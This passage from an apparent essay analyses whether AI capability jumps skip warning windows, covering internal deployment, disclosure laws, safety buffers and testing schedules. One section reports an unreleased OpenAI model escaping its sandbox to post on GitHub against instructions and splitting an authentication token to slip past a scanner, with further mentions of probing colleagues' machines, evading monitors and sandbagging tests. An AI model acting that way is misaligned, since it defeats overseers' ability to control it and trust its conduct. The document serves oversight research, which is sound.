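The 4% chance of a skip for a 5-point window comes from a single step, from o1-mini to o1. Without it, the chance would be zero for a 5-point window and 16% for a 2-point window. That step exceeds the 5-point window by 1.03 points, which is less than the uncertainty in its size. A standard check is to recalculate the result using twelve steps drawn at random from the original twelve, allowing repeats. In 35% of such draws, that step doesn't appear and the estimated chance of a skip is zero.

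Starting the series one model earlier raises the skip chance because it adds the 6.6-point step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini. The chance doubles to 8% for a 5-point window and rises to 37% for a 2-point window.

Steps larger than any in the series would have an even greater effect. Suppose one step in fifty is 15 points and the rest resemble the twelve. Twelve steps would then have a 78% chance of including no 15-point step, so the record can hardly rule this out. But the chance of skipping a 5-point window would be 12%, three times as high. The large steps would make up only 2% of all steps but cover about 12% of the line.

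Epoch AI's trend suggests that a large step in the near future might be about 7 points. The upper end of its 90% prediction interval for a record-setting model in mid-November 2026 is about 174, and Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra 167. A step that large would be bigger than any since GPT-4. The interval assumes that the recent trend continues and that models scatter around it as they have before, so it doesn't include the effect of a new method.

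The pace of progress may also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best score became 90% faster in April 2024, so steps from before and after that date may not belong in the same calculation. The skip chance depends only on the ratio of the window to the steps. If every step doubled in size, a 5-point window would have the same skip chance as a 2.5-point window does now, which is 17%. If every step were ten times as large, the 5-point window's skip chance would be 78%.

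There is some reason to expect larger steps. thezvi reports that METR estimates AI is speeding up AI research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. According to Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck over the following twelve months and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR's figure is a subjective estimate for one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The recent steps may already include much of this speedup, so multiplying them by 1.9 would be wrong. Faster research also wouldn't raise the chance of a skip if developers released models more often and kept the steps the same size.

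### Which models and which abilities count

A series of records leaves out most releases. This doesn't bias the chance of a skip, which depends only on the models that set records, but it makes the count of models in the window too low. For example, Epoch AI's September table lists eight models with scores between 157.5 and 162.5, and only three of them set a record. The other five included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. All of them came out before any model in the table scored above 162.5, so each could have given a warning in time if the window had covered that range.

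Missing scores can distort the steps themselves. GPT-6 Astra appeared to raise the record by about 4.5 points over Fable 5. But Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out just before it, 164. The single large step was therefore two smaller ones. If the calculation for a 2-point window includes Astra as one 4.5-point step, the chance of a skip is 32%. With Fable 5.1 in between, it is about 25%. (The second figure is rough because it mixes scores from two editions of the index.)

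A missing score can also hide a large step between models. Claude Mythos Preview has no score. If it was as capable as Fable 5, the chance that Anthropic's models skip the window rises from 7% to 14% for a 5-point window and from 46% to 54% for a 2-point window.

The abilities that matter for danger may not follow the general index. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored only 164 on its software engineering index, 3 points behind Fable 5.1. If danger depended on software engineering, Astra wouldn't count as a step. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. Such a model could reach a danger level there without setting a record on the general index.

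High scores don't always mean that a model can do real work. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The remaining weakness could be what keeps these models below the danger level. If so, the relevant step may be the one that removes it, and the size of that step on the ECI is a poor guide to how abruptly the weakness will disappear.

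### A window that moves

So far W has been constant, but the danger level depends on the world as well as on the AI. If people fix the flaws in widely used software, an AI needs more skill to break into it, so the danger level rises and the window widens.

AI may help with this by finding software flaws that developers can fix before a later AI uses them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI gives only to approved security customers, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Nobody knows how much safety this adds, measured in ECI points, and attackers with a similar model could look for the same flaws.

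Suppose that better defences raise the danger level by 4 points a year, a made-up rate, while the record rises by 14. The gap then closes by 10 points a year, so a 5-point window takes six months to cross instead of a little over four, and about 3.2 models arrive in that time instead of 2.3. Work on defences can therefore provide more warnings even if developers don't change their models or release schedules.

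The window can also narrow. Its lower edge rises if models get better at hiding misbehaviour or if developers train away the clumsy failures that people would have noticed. The danger level falls if companies give AI control of more important systems, because an AI then needs less skill to do irreversible harm. Even if AI keeps improving in steps like the recent ones, narrowing the window from 5 points to 3 would triple the chance of a skip, from 4% to 12%.

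## Models that exist before the public sees them

A developer can train a model, let its own staff use it for months, and never release it. Outsiders see only the next model the developer releases, so several steps inside the company look like one large step. Nearly all the steps measured above are between released models, so some may combine several smaller ones.

Suppose a company's public model scores 100 on a made-up scale. The company then builds models that score 102, 104 and 106, and releases only the last, so the public sees one jump of 6 points instead of the three steps of 2 that staff see. If the warning window runs from 100.5 to 105.5, no public model falls within it, but the internal models at 102 and 104 do. The company is already running the model at 106, which is past the danger level, before anyone outside has reason to think that any model has reached the window.

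If the company keeps releasing only every third model, a 5-point window placed at random has a one-in-six chance of containing no public model, although it always contains at least two internal ones. The effect on the real record would be larger because its steps are uneven. If the public had seen only every third record-setter after o1-mini (o3, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Fable 5), the average step would have been 6.5 ECI points instead of 2.15, and the chance of a 5-point window containing no public model would have been 29% instead of 4%.

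A company that releases every model six weeks late still shows the public every step, just later. If the company withholds a model altogether, or replaces it before release, the public sees two steps merged into one.

### What happened at the missing levels

How much a hidden step matters depends on what the developer did between the two public models. If it tested the models at 102 and 104, it had two chances to see a failure, though only people inside the company received the warning.

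The developer may instead have put those models to work without testing them for dangerous behaviour. Failures can still happen, and real work may provoke some that a test would not. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies often give staff "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal models may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. But a busy engineer may mistake a failure for an ordinary bug, so detection is probably less likely than in a proper test.

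Companies may test a model less strictly before internal use than before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked developers what they require before broad internal use of a frontier model. The answer options ranged from no formal risk management to the same effort as for an external release.

The skip happens for everyone only if the developer never stopped training between the two levels. Capability then rises from 100 to 106 within a single training run, and nobody uses or tests a model at 102 or 104. The developer is as surprised as the public, unless it saved and tested copies of the model during training.

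All these histories look the same to outsiders, who see one public step of 6 points. The public record can therefore show that outsiders had no model to learn from, but not whether the developer had one.

Internal systems can also change without clear versions. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can keep training a model on its own code, connect it to new tools and split it into variants, with no release date that would require a test. This resembles the smooth rise in capability described at the start, because people are using the system at every level it passes through. They have more chances to notice a failure than they would if capability rose in steps, but an assessment made in January may be a poor guide to the system in use in March.

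Internal use can also lower the danger level, because a model that writes a company's training code needs less skill to do lasting harm than a chatbot with no access to the company's computers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model doing AI research could manipulate safety work or corrupt the data used to train its successors. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar point about tests that companies run just before release. Such tests suit products like cars, where the main risk is to the customer, but an AI can do harm before it has any customers.

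### How long models stay inside

The longest documented delays between developing a model and releasing it date from a few years ago. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck says that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. OpenAI had a reasoning prototype, known as Q*, ten months before it released o1-preview in September 2024.

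Models without reasoning were gaining about 6 ECI points a year, so those two delays correspond to roughly 3.5 and 5 points of ordinary progress. Secrecy accounts for only part of the delays, because a model fresh from pretraining still needs post-training and tests, and Q* still had to be developed into o1. The large steps to o1-mini and o1 came at the end of the ten-month delay. Unreleased versions may well have reached some of the levels in between, but the index has no scores for them.

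Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say that it was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it in April 2026, while Buck puts the gap between internal deployment and published test results at one month. If Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was about as capable, the public got a model of that level roughly three months after Anthropic's staff did.

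During the restricted phase, outsiders could see that capability had risen with Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a large gain in cyber abilities. But outsiders couldn't use the model widely enough to find failures that Anthropic and its partners had missed.

Buck also guesses that an outsider today would have to see 2.5 months into the future to be as well informed as an employee of a frontier AI company, counting only information that helps make AI go well. The median answer from the company employees he asked was similar. Buck is unusually well connected, so the gap is presumably larger for most outsiders.

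At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, 2.5 months of progress is about 2.9 points, somewhat more than the average step between records. This figure probably overstates how far internal models are ahead. Buck thinks employees no longer learn about capabilities much sooner than everyone else, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. He thinks the most important inside knowledge is instead about how companies train models to behave and what goes wrong when they do.

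Faster progress partly offsets the effect of a shorter wait before release. Models improve as much in a little over four months at 14 points a year as they do in ten months at 6 points a year. If AI speeds up AI research further, unreleased models could move more than one step ahead of public ones in even a few weeks.

The wait before release may also grow again. If one company's models sped up its own research enough to put it clearly ahead, it would have less reason to release them. Buck expects the leading company to become more secretive just when information matters most, and he worries that the public might comment on decisions that are already irreversible. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it. Its example is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which an AI fully automates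 AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence by December. By then the leaders of the AI company and the government defer to that system, so the post argues that people have to intervene earlier.

Holding a model back gives the developer time to find its faults before millions of people use it. But it also means that fewer people are looking for those faults, and that outsiders are preparing for a model weaker than the best one in existence.

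### A model that OpenAI paused

Developers are often the first to see a failure because they have the model first and can read records of what it did. A failure seen only inside the company can still serve as a warning if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the best documented example. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction in their sandbox, the closed environment in which they ran, but this one often kept trying to get round it.

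In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a substantial improvement. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat system, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and posted its work on GitHub.

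OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. When the AI company Prime Intellect tested Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model, on the contest, Opus also found the method, built on it and credited the source. The failure was public, but OpenAI's account gives no sign that the other participants knew a model had broken out of a sandbox to make the post. Without knowing that, they could not recognise it as misbehaviour.

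In another case, OpenAI gave the model a problem that other systems had already solved in private submissions. The model tried to fetch their solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, to keep the scanner from detecting the whole string. It stated this purpose in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

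OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session, because each action may look harmless on its own. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

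OpenAI then let some staff use the model again and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks. The incident was a useful warning by the standard of the previous section, because OpenAI changed both the model and its surroundings before restoring access.

The evidence that the fix worked is weaker. It comes from the company itself, the replay was small, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing twice. In one case that OpenAI called low in severity, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. A model that had learned to avoid the monitor would probably also produce a few quiet weeks, but this model was open about the scanner, which makes that less likely.

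In this case, OpenAI could act on the internal warning at once because it controlled the model. Other developers could act only when they heard about it, and OpenAI published its full account several weeks after restoring access. At the usual pace of new records, a competitor could have built an equally persistent model in the meantime. An internal warning is enough if one company can prevent the danger by fixing or pausing its own model, but the company has to share the warning if prevention requires a government or several companies acting together.

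### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. To "deploy" means to give a third party access for ordinary use, so a model that only staff use needs no public report.

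SB 53 requires large developers to publish a general plan for managing the risks of using their models internally. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office.

Three months is a long time compared with the typical interval between new models. If a model enters internal use at a random point in the quarter, the next summary is about 45 days away on average, which is most of a typical interval between records. A company that builds models as often as the public record advances could start using a model internally and replace it between two summaries. Kwon and Casper add that regulators receive no underlying test data and cannot independently check what a company tells them. SB 53 also requires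 developers to review their safety assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but doesn't define the word.

Developers have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A warning could therefore leave the company much sooner than it would in a quarterly summary. But the definition of a critical safety incident leaves out many of the weak warnings that the count of generations depends on. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deceiving the developer to get round its monitoring counts without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Splitting a token to fool a scanner might not qualify.

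New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) is similar but somewhat stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amending bill introduced in January, requires the same quarterly summaries, but a developer that wants another schedule needs the state's agreement. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one has happened. From 2028, the responsible office must publish combined, anonymous information about incidents each year. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

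The European Union's rules are harder to interpret. Developers can sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code calls for detailed reports on the riskiest models, and Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that these reports describe how the developer has used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models. But Kwon and Casper explain that the duty to provide these reports begins when the developer places the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

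Arguably, this also covers internal models. A recital of the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes the developer's own use, so most models that do real work inside a company would then qualify. Kwon and Casper find this reading plausible but say key boundaries remain untested. Maheshwari and colleagues are more confident, and read the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as requiring risk reports on internal use. Under the Code, developers should also update a report when a model's capabilities change materially, but they judge what is material. A series of small changes might never trigger an update, even if together they amount to a full step.

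### What outside evaluators can see

Some outsiders get a closer look through voluntary arrangements. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work, and Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered questions for the review. Anthropic and OpenAI have both given British and American government testers unreleased versions of the filters that block harmful requests. The testers found weaknesses that let them get around the filters, and the companies then fixed them.

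These arrangements improve safeguards, but most would not reveal a hidden step. Testers who examine a filter learn whether it can be beaten, but they may learn nothing about how the newest model behaves in daily work. The companies also decide whom to admit and what to show them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must give the regulator their trial plans before the trials start.

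Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose several facts about the models they use for sensitive internal work. The most useful for counting generations is how far those models differ from the public ones, especially in areas such as cyber attack. Developers would also disclose how their internal models score on a few benchmarks of AI research, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would report new scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Reporting at every update matters more than reporting every 90 days, because it would let outsiders see each internal step even when several fell within one quarter.

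Developers may object that early scores could reveal a new training run to competitors and push them to go faster, and that details of the safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues answer that the public could get summaries while regulators and auditors see the details in confidence. This would be enough to count the models the public hasn't seen. In the example at the start, a regulator who received the scores 102 and 104 would know that the company had taken three steps of 2 points, and could ask what its staff had seen at each one.

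## How developers space their tests and set safety margins

AI developers have their own version of the warning window, which they call a safety buffer. They test models for a milder form of a dangerous ability, and strengthen safeguards or stop training when a model shows it. The buffer is the distance between the level of ability that triggers this response and the level the developer considers dangerous. A model can trigger the response without misbehaving, because the tests measure what it can do. But if the tests are too far apart, a model can cross the whole buffer between two of them, just as a large step can skip the warning window.

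### What a buffer looks like in practice

Anthropic (2023) built a buffer into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger slightly below the level it was worried about. It explained that a model could overshoot a threshold because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time.

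The draft test for self-copying had five tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered the response. A model could therefore trigger the response while failing most of its attempts. Anthropic chose this low pass mark to create the buffer.

If a model triggered the test, Anthropic would activate the ASL-3 protections or, if they weren't ready, pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

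The top of this buffer is well below the danger level as defined here. Anthropic's early guess at ASL-4 included a model that could copy itself and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. It thought systems that could survive concerted human resistance might belong at a higher level. So if a model overshot the ASL-3 threshold, there would probably still be time for later tests, provided the company had written them. Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it trained any ASL-3 model.

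### How a buffer fails

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (MIRI, 2024) argue that a buffer relies on two assumptions, both of which they consider poorly supported. The first is that there is a milder ability evaluators can measure, and the second is that they will detect it before the dangerous one appears.

A safety margin can fail if the gap between the tested ability and the dangerous one is smaller than the developer expected. Suppose that, on a made-up scale, a test triggers at 50, and the developer expects danger at 56 and tests every 4 points. A model doesn't trigger the test at 49 but does at 53. If the dangerous ability arrives at 52, the model gains it between the two tests. More frequent tests would solve this problem.

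More frequent tests don't help if the milder ability doesn't appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a third factor could produce both abilities at once. For example, better planning might let a model do both a simple hacking task and a full attack when it could do neither before. A better method of getting work out of a model could also raise both abilities together.

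They don't estimate how often either failure would happen. The evidence on continuity discussed earlier suggests that milder versions of an ability usually come first, as partial success did on the 32-step network attack, but these may not be the versions that evaluators chose to test.

The consequences of a failed buffer depend on the risk. A developer worried about people misusing a model can still catch the ability in a test after training and decide not to release the model, as long as nobody steals the weights. That test may come too late if the worry is that the AI will act on its own, because training and internal use already give it opportunities to do so. A misaligned model might also fail the test on purpose, so it could cross the buffer undetected.

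### Effective compute and the first numerical rules

The early policies measured the space between tests in *effective compute*, which is roughly the amount of computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. Suppose a developer used 10 units of computation to train last year's model and another 10 to train this year's, but better methods now get as much out of 10 units as last year's methods would have got out of 40. The new model's effective compute is 40 units, four times last year's.

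Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from how capabilities grow with scale, for example from how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in May 2024, similarly defined it as a measure that combines model size, amount of data, computation and better algorithms. Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. That makes sense if the model and its training data grow in proportion, because computation depends on their product and the square root of 6 is about 2.4.

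Better tools and some kinds of later training can make a model much more useful without making it better at predicting text, so both companies also set a calendar interval:

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New tests after effective compute rises by | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| New tests at least every | 3 months | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Intended buffer | 6-fold | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
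| Status | Commitment | Aim |

*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Google DeepMind had only said it was "aiming" to test at these intervals. In a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Anthropic described regular tests along the compute scaling curve as one of the two major components of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

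Anthropic's buffer was larger than its test interval. Suppose a model at 100 units of effective compute is just too weak to trigger the test, and the next model tested, at 400 units, triggers it. If the buffer really is sixfold, the dangerous ability appears at about 600 units, so effective compute can still grow 1.5-fold (600/400) between the start of the second test and that point.

Anthropic intended this remainder to let training continue safely while evaluators worked. If a training run uses chips at a constant rate, 1.5 times as much computation takes 1.5 times as long, so a run that reached the second test after four months could continue for two more months before using up the remainder.

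The same 1.5-fold margin would also have to cover improvements that effective compute misses, such as a better harness built after the test. If training has used up the margin, nothing is left for them. Even if the developer pauses training during the test, 1.5-fold is not much, because single improvements of this kind have often been worth about fivefold in a particular field, according to the analysis Forethought cites. Anthropic dealt with part of the problem by testing models with the best techniques it knew of and by counting abilities that a model could gain from further training at less than 1% of its original cost, but it couldn't account for techniques that nobody had invented yet.

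Google DeepMind's safety buffer equalled the interval between its tests, which leaves no spare margin. In the worst case, a model that falls just short of triggering one test reaches the dangerous level when the next test is due. The company would then have to stop training during the test to be sure the model didn't cross that level.

These intervals are long compared with the steps between models. At the rough growth rate of 11-fold a year used earlier, effective compute at the frontier takes about seven months to rise fourfold and nine months to rise sixfold. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, frontier models gain about 8 and 10 points in those periods, or four to five average steps between records. With ordinary growth, the three-month rule would therefore usually require a test before the compute rule does. The compute rule matters more during an unusually large training run,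 which can raise effective compute several-fold within weeks.

If the real gap is smaller than planned, the skip formula for equal steps gives the chance that no test falls inside it. The gap and the interval between tests are both multiples, so the formula uses their logarithms. The chance is 1 − ln(gap)/ln(interval), or zero if the gap is at least as large as the interval.

| Actual gap between trigger and danger | Chance of a miss, tests every 4-fold | Chance of a miss, tests every 6-fold |
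|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 0% | 0% |
| 4-fold | 0% | 23% |
| 3-fold | 21% | 39% |
| 2-fold | 50% | 61% |

The table leaves out the three-month tests and assumes that the gap is equally likely to start anywhere between two tests. It also treats tests as instantaneous, so the real risk during a fast training run would be somewhat higher. Anthropic suggested it might test at every doubling for higher safety levels. That would reduce every figure in the table to zero but require twice as many tests as the fourfold rule.

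### What Anthropic requires now

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. It now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Similarly, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says the company's measures will reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

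Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, bases its reporting schedule on the calendar and the company's judgement rather than on effective compute. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and these reports will not accompany every release. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed.

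These rules govern publication, and Anthropic may test more often than it reports. But the regular schedule alone would miss some generations. Anthropic's own records have come about 76 days apart on average, so one or two record-setting models would typically arrive between Risk Reports. The extra analyses are supposed to cover these models, but they depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is significantly better or riskier. For an internal model, the 30 days begin when Anthropic decides this, which may be some time after staff start using it.

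A test that begins only after somebody notices a jump can find an overshoot but can't prevent one, because by then the model already exists and may be in use. Testing at a fixed interval also allows some overshoot, but it limits the amount in advance and doesn't depend on anyone noticing something unusual. However, it can require costly tests when little has changed and still miss a sudden gain from a new method.

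Companies also leave themselves a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, mostly drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. The paper says thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and that vague commitments make it difficult to predict what a company will do. It assessed written promises rather than practice, and it predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. In the same month as that study, METR found that nine of twelve published policies specified how often to test, as cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

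### A threshold based on the rate of progress

Developers can also base a trigger on how fast models improve rather than what they can do. Companies already do this for automated AI research, where the worry is that AI will speed up its own development. A model can reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research by making a generation's worth of improvement possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic's highest threshold includes a doubling of the rate of progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

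Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds can be equivalent in one sense. Three months at five times the usual rate delivers fifteen months' worth of progress, which is twelve more than usual, and a year at twice the usual rate adds the same amount. They propose a common threshold of at least five times the usual rate for at least three months, which all the leading companies should be able to accept.

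To apply it, an auditor would take the ECI scores of one company's record-setting models. If model n has score C and release date t, its rate of improvement since the model k places earlier is

r(n, k) = (C_n − C_{n−k}) / (t_n − t_{n−k}).

The company crosses the threshold if this rate is at least five times a baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024, because otherwise steady acceleration would keep raising it and nobody would ever detect a break. If a company releases models often, the three-month condition means the auditor has to skip the last one or two and compare against an earlier model.

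The method's worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, which scored about 161 points on Anthropic's version of the index. Opus 4.6 scored 152 but came out only 61 days earlier, so the calculation starts from Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. The gain of 16 points in 134 days is a rate of 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points a year, so the ratio is 2.66, well below five. Measuring from Opus 4.6 would have given a ratio of 3.29. Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so the figures are approximate, and they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

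Comparing scores across several models makes the result less sensitive to error in any one score, which helps because the gain from one model to the next is often smaller than the uncertainty. But it also makes a real jump look smaller. If a company's models gained nothing for ten weeks and then 15 points in the next three, the rate over the three months would be 60 points a year, only 3.7 times the baseline, so the jump wouldn't count.

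The threshold is also far too high to protect a narrow warning window. Five times the baseline is about 82 points a year, or roughly 20 points in three months. Even if progress were smooth, AI would cross a 5-point window in about three weeks, long before the three months were up. Anterola and colleagues present their proposal as a minimum that companies can exceed. They acknowledge that the measure is backward-looking, because a new model has not yet contributed to the progress that produced it. They also note that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold, so auditors may need to see internal models.

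Anthropic's rule has a similar tension. Under version 3.4, progress triggers the alarm only if it is at least double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It measures that fastest rate over at least three model generations. Version 3.2, which Anterola and colleagues quote, contained only the first comparison. A long baseline protects against false alarms from one lucky release, but the second condition may delay the alarm.

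### Testing checkpoints during training

A developer can get more observations from the same number of models by testing *checkpoints*, copies of a model's weights saved during training. If its public models go from 100 to 106, it might test checkpoints at 102 and 104, even if it never finishes or uses a model at either level. Only checkpoint tests can catch a dangerous ability before training ends, which matters most if the AI might act on its own.

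Tests spaced by multiples of computation can be months apart late in a training run. If an eight-month run uses chips at a constant rate and is tested at every fourfold increase in computation, one test could come at two months and the next only at the end. Testing at every doubling would add a test at four months but still leave a four-month gap after it, so a developer near a threshold might prefer to test every few weeks.

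Unfinished models are hard to test fairly. Anthropic warned that a checkpoint may lack abilities that come from later fine-tuning, which can be slow or expensive, and that performance may not rise steadily with computation midway through a training run. A checkpoint may therefore do poorly only because it hasn't yet been trained to use tools. Anthropic planned to give checkpoints some fine-tuning before testing them, and said that at high safety levels it might do the full fine-tuning, which makes the test more informative but considerably more expensive.

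A checkpoint can also show what a model is able to do without showing how it would behave. An unfinished model that has never worked on a long project hasn't had the chance to break a rule to complete one. Checkpoints from later in training, when the model practises such projects, are more likely to reveal the misbehaviour that people would recognise as a warning. Developers gain the most from testing these later checkpoints, especially when several releases share one base model and most of the improvement comes from post-training.

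### Smaller and more frequent releases

Releasing smaller improvements more often puts more finished models between a visible failure and danger. OpenAI has long defended this kind of policy, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that the company and the public learn more from using a series of gradually stronger systems than from preparing in private for one very strong system. Millions of users try things that no evaluator would think of, and institutions have time to adapt to each improvement.

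If developers split each of the twelve ECI steps in half, a 5-point window would contain 4.6 record-setting models on average instead of 2.3, and the chance of skipping a 2-point window would fall from 28% to about 8%.

Careful testing doesn't get faster when releases become more frequent. A team that spends three weeks on each flagship from OpenAI and Anthropic is already busy for about 70% of the year. If the rate of releases doubled, it would have to cut each test to about two weeks, test every other model or get help. Smaller releases also don't leave more time to respond. At the recent pace, the ECI record rises by about 2.3 points in two months, whether through one release or five.

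Testing less thoroughly when a model has changed less would help. Anthropic's first policy allowed for tests in stages, starting with one as simple as a multiple-choice exam and continuing to the expensive tests only if a model did well. The developer should then measure the total gain since the last full test, not just since the last release, or a long series of small improvements might never require another full test. Frequent releases are probably better for warnings than rare ones if developers do this, but otherwise they mostly make users more likely to stumble on a failure and leave fewer chances for anyone to understand it.

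### Re-testing old models with new tools

Evaluators can also learn more from models they already have. In one set of tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When researchers gave it a new set of tools, Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart use this case to argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

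A model can therefore be much closer to danger than its test result suggested. An evaluator who saw 5% might have concluded that the trigger was several generations away. Re-testing with better tools corrects that mistake without waiting for a new model. It also shows how much the tools raise the score, which helps developers decide how large a safety buffer should be.

Re-testing an older model with better tools can fill in some of the levels that new models skipped. Suppose one model scores 149 and its successor 156, so neither lands in a window from 150 to 155. If better tools let the older model do what would normally take a score of 152, researchers may see failures typical of that level. The match is imperfect, because tools may improve one skill and leave others unchanged. The failures also serve as a warning only if researchers see them before a dangerous successor arrives.

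Under Anthropic's first policy, if a released model later proved able to pass the dangerous-capability tests, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Stelling and colleagues argue more generally that developers should update their safeguards when outside tools improve, even if the model stays the same. Re-testing every model with every new tool would be impractical. The best candidates are the strongest models still in wide use, since those are the models a new tool could suddenly make dangerous.

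### Giving defenders a new model first

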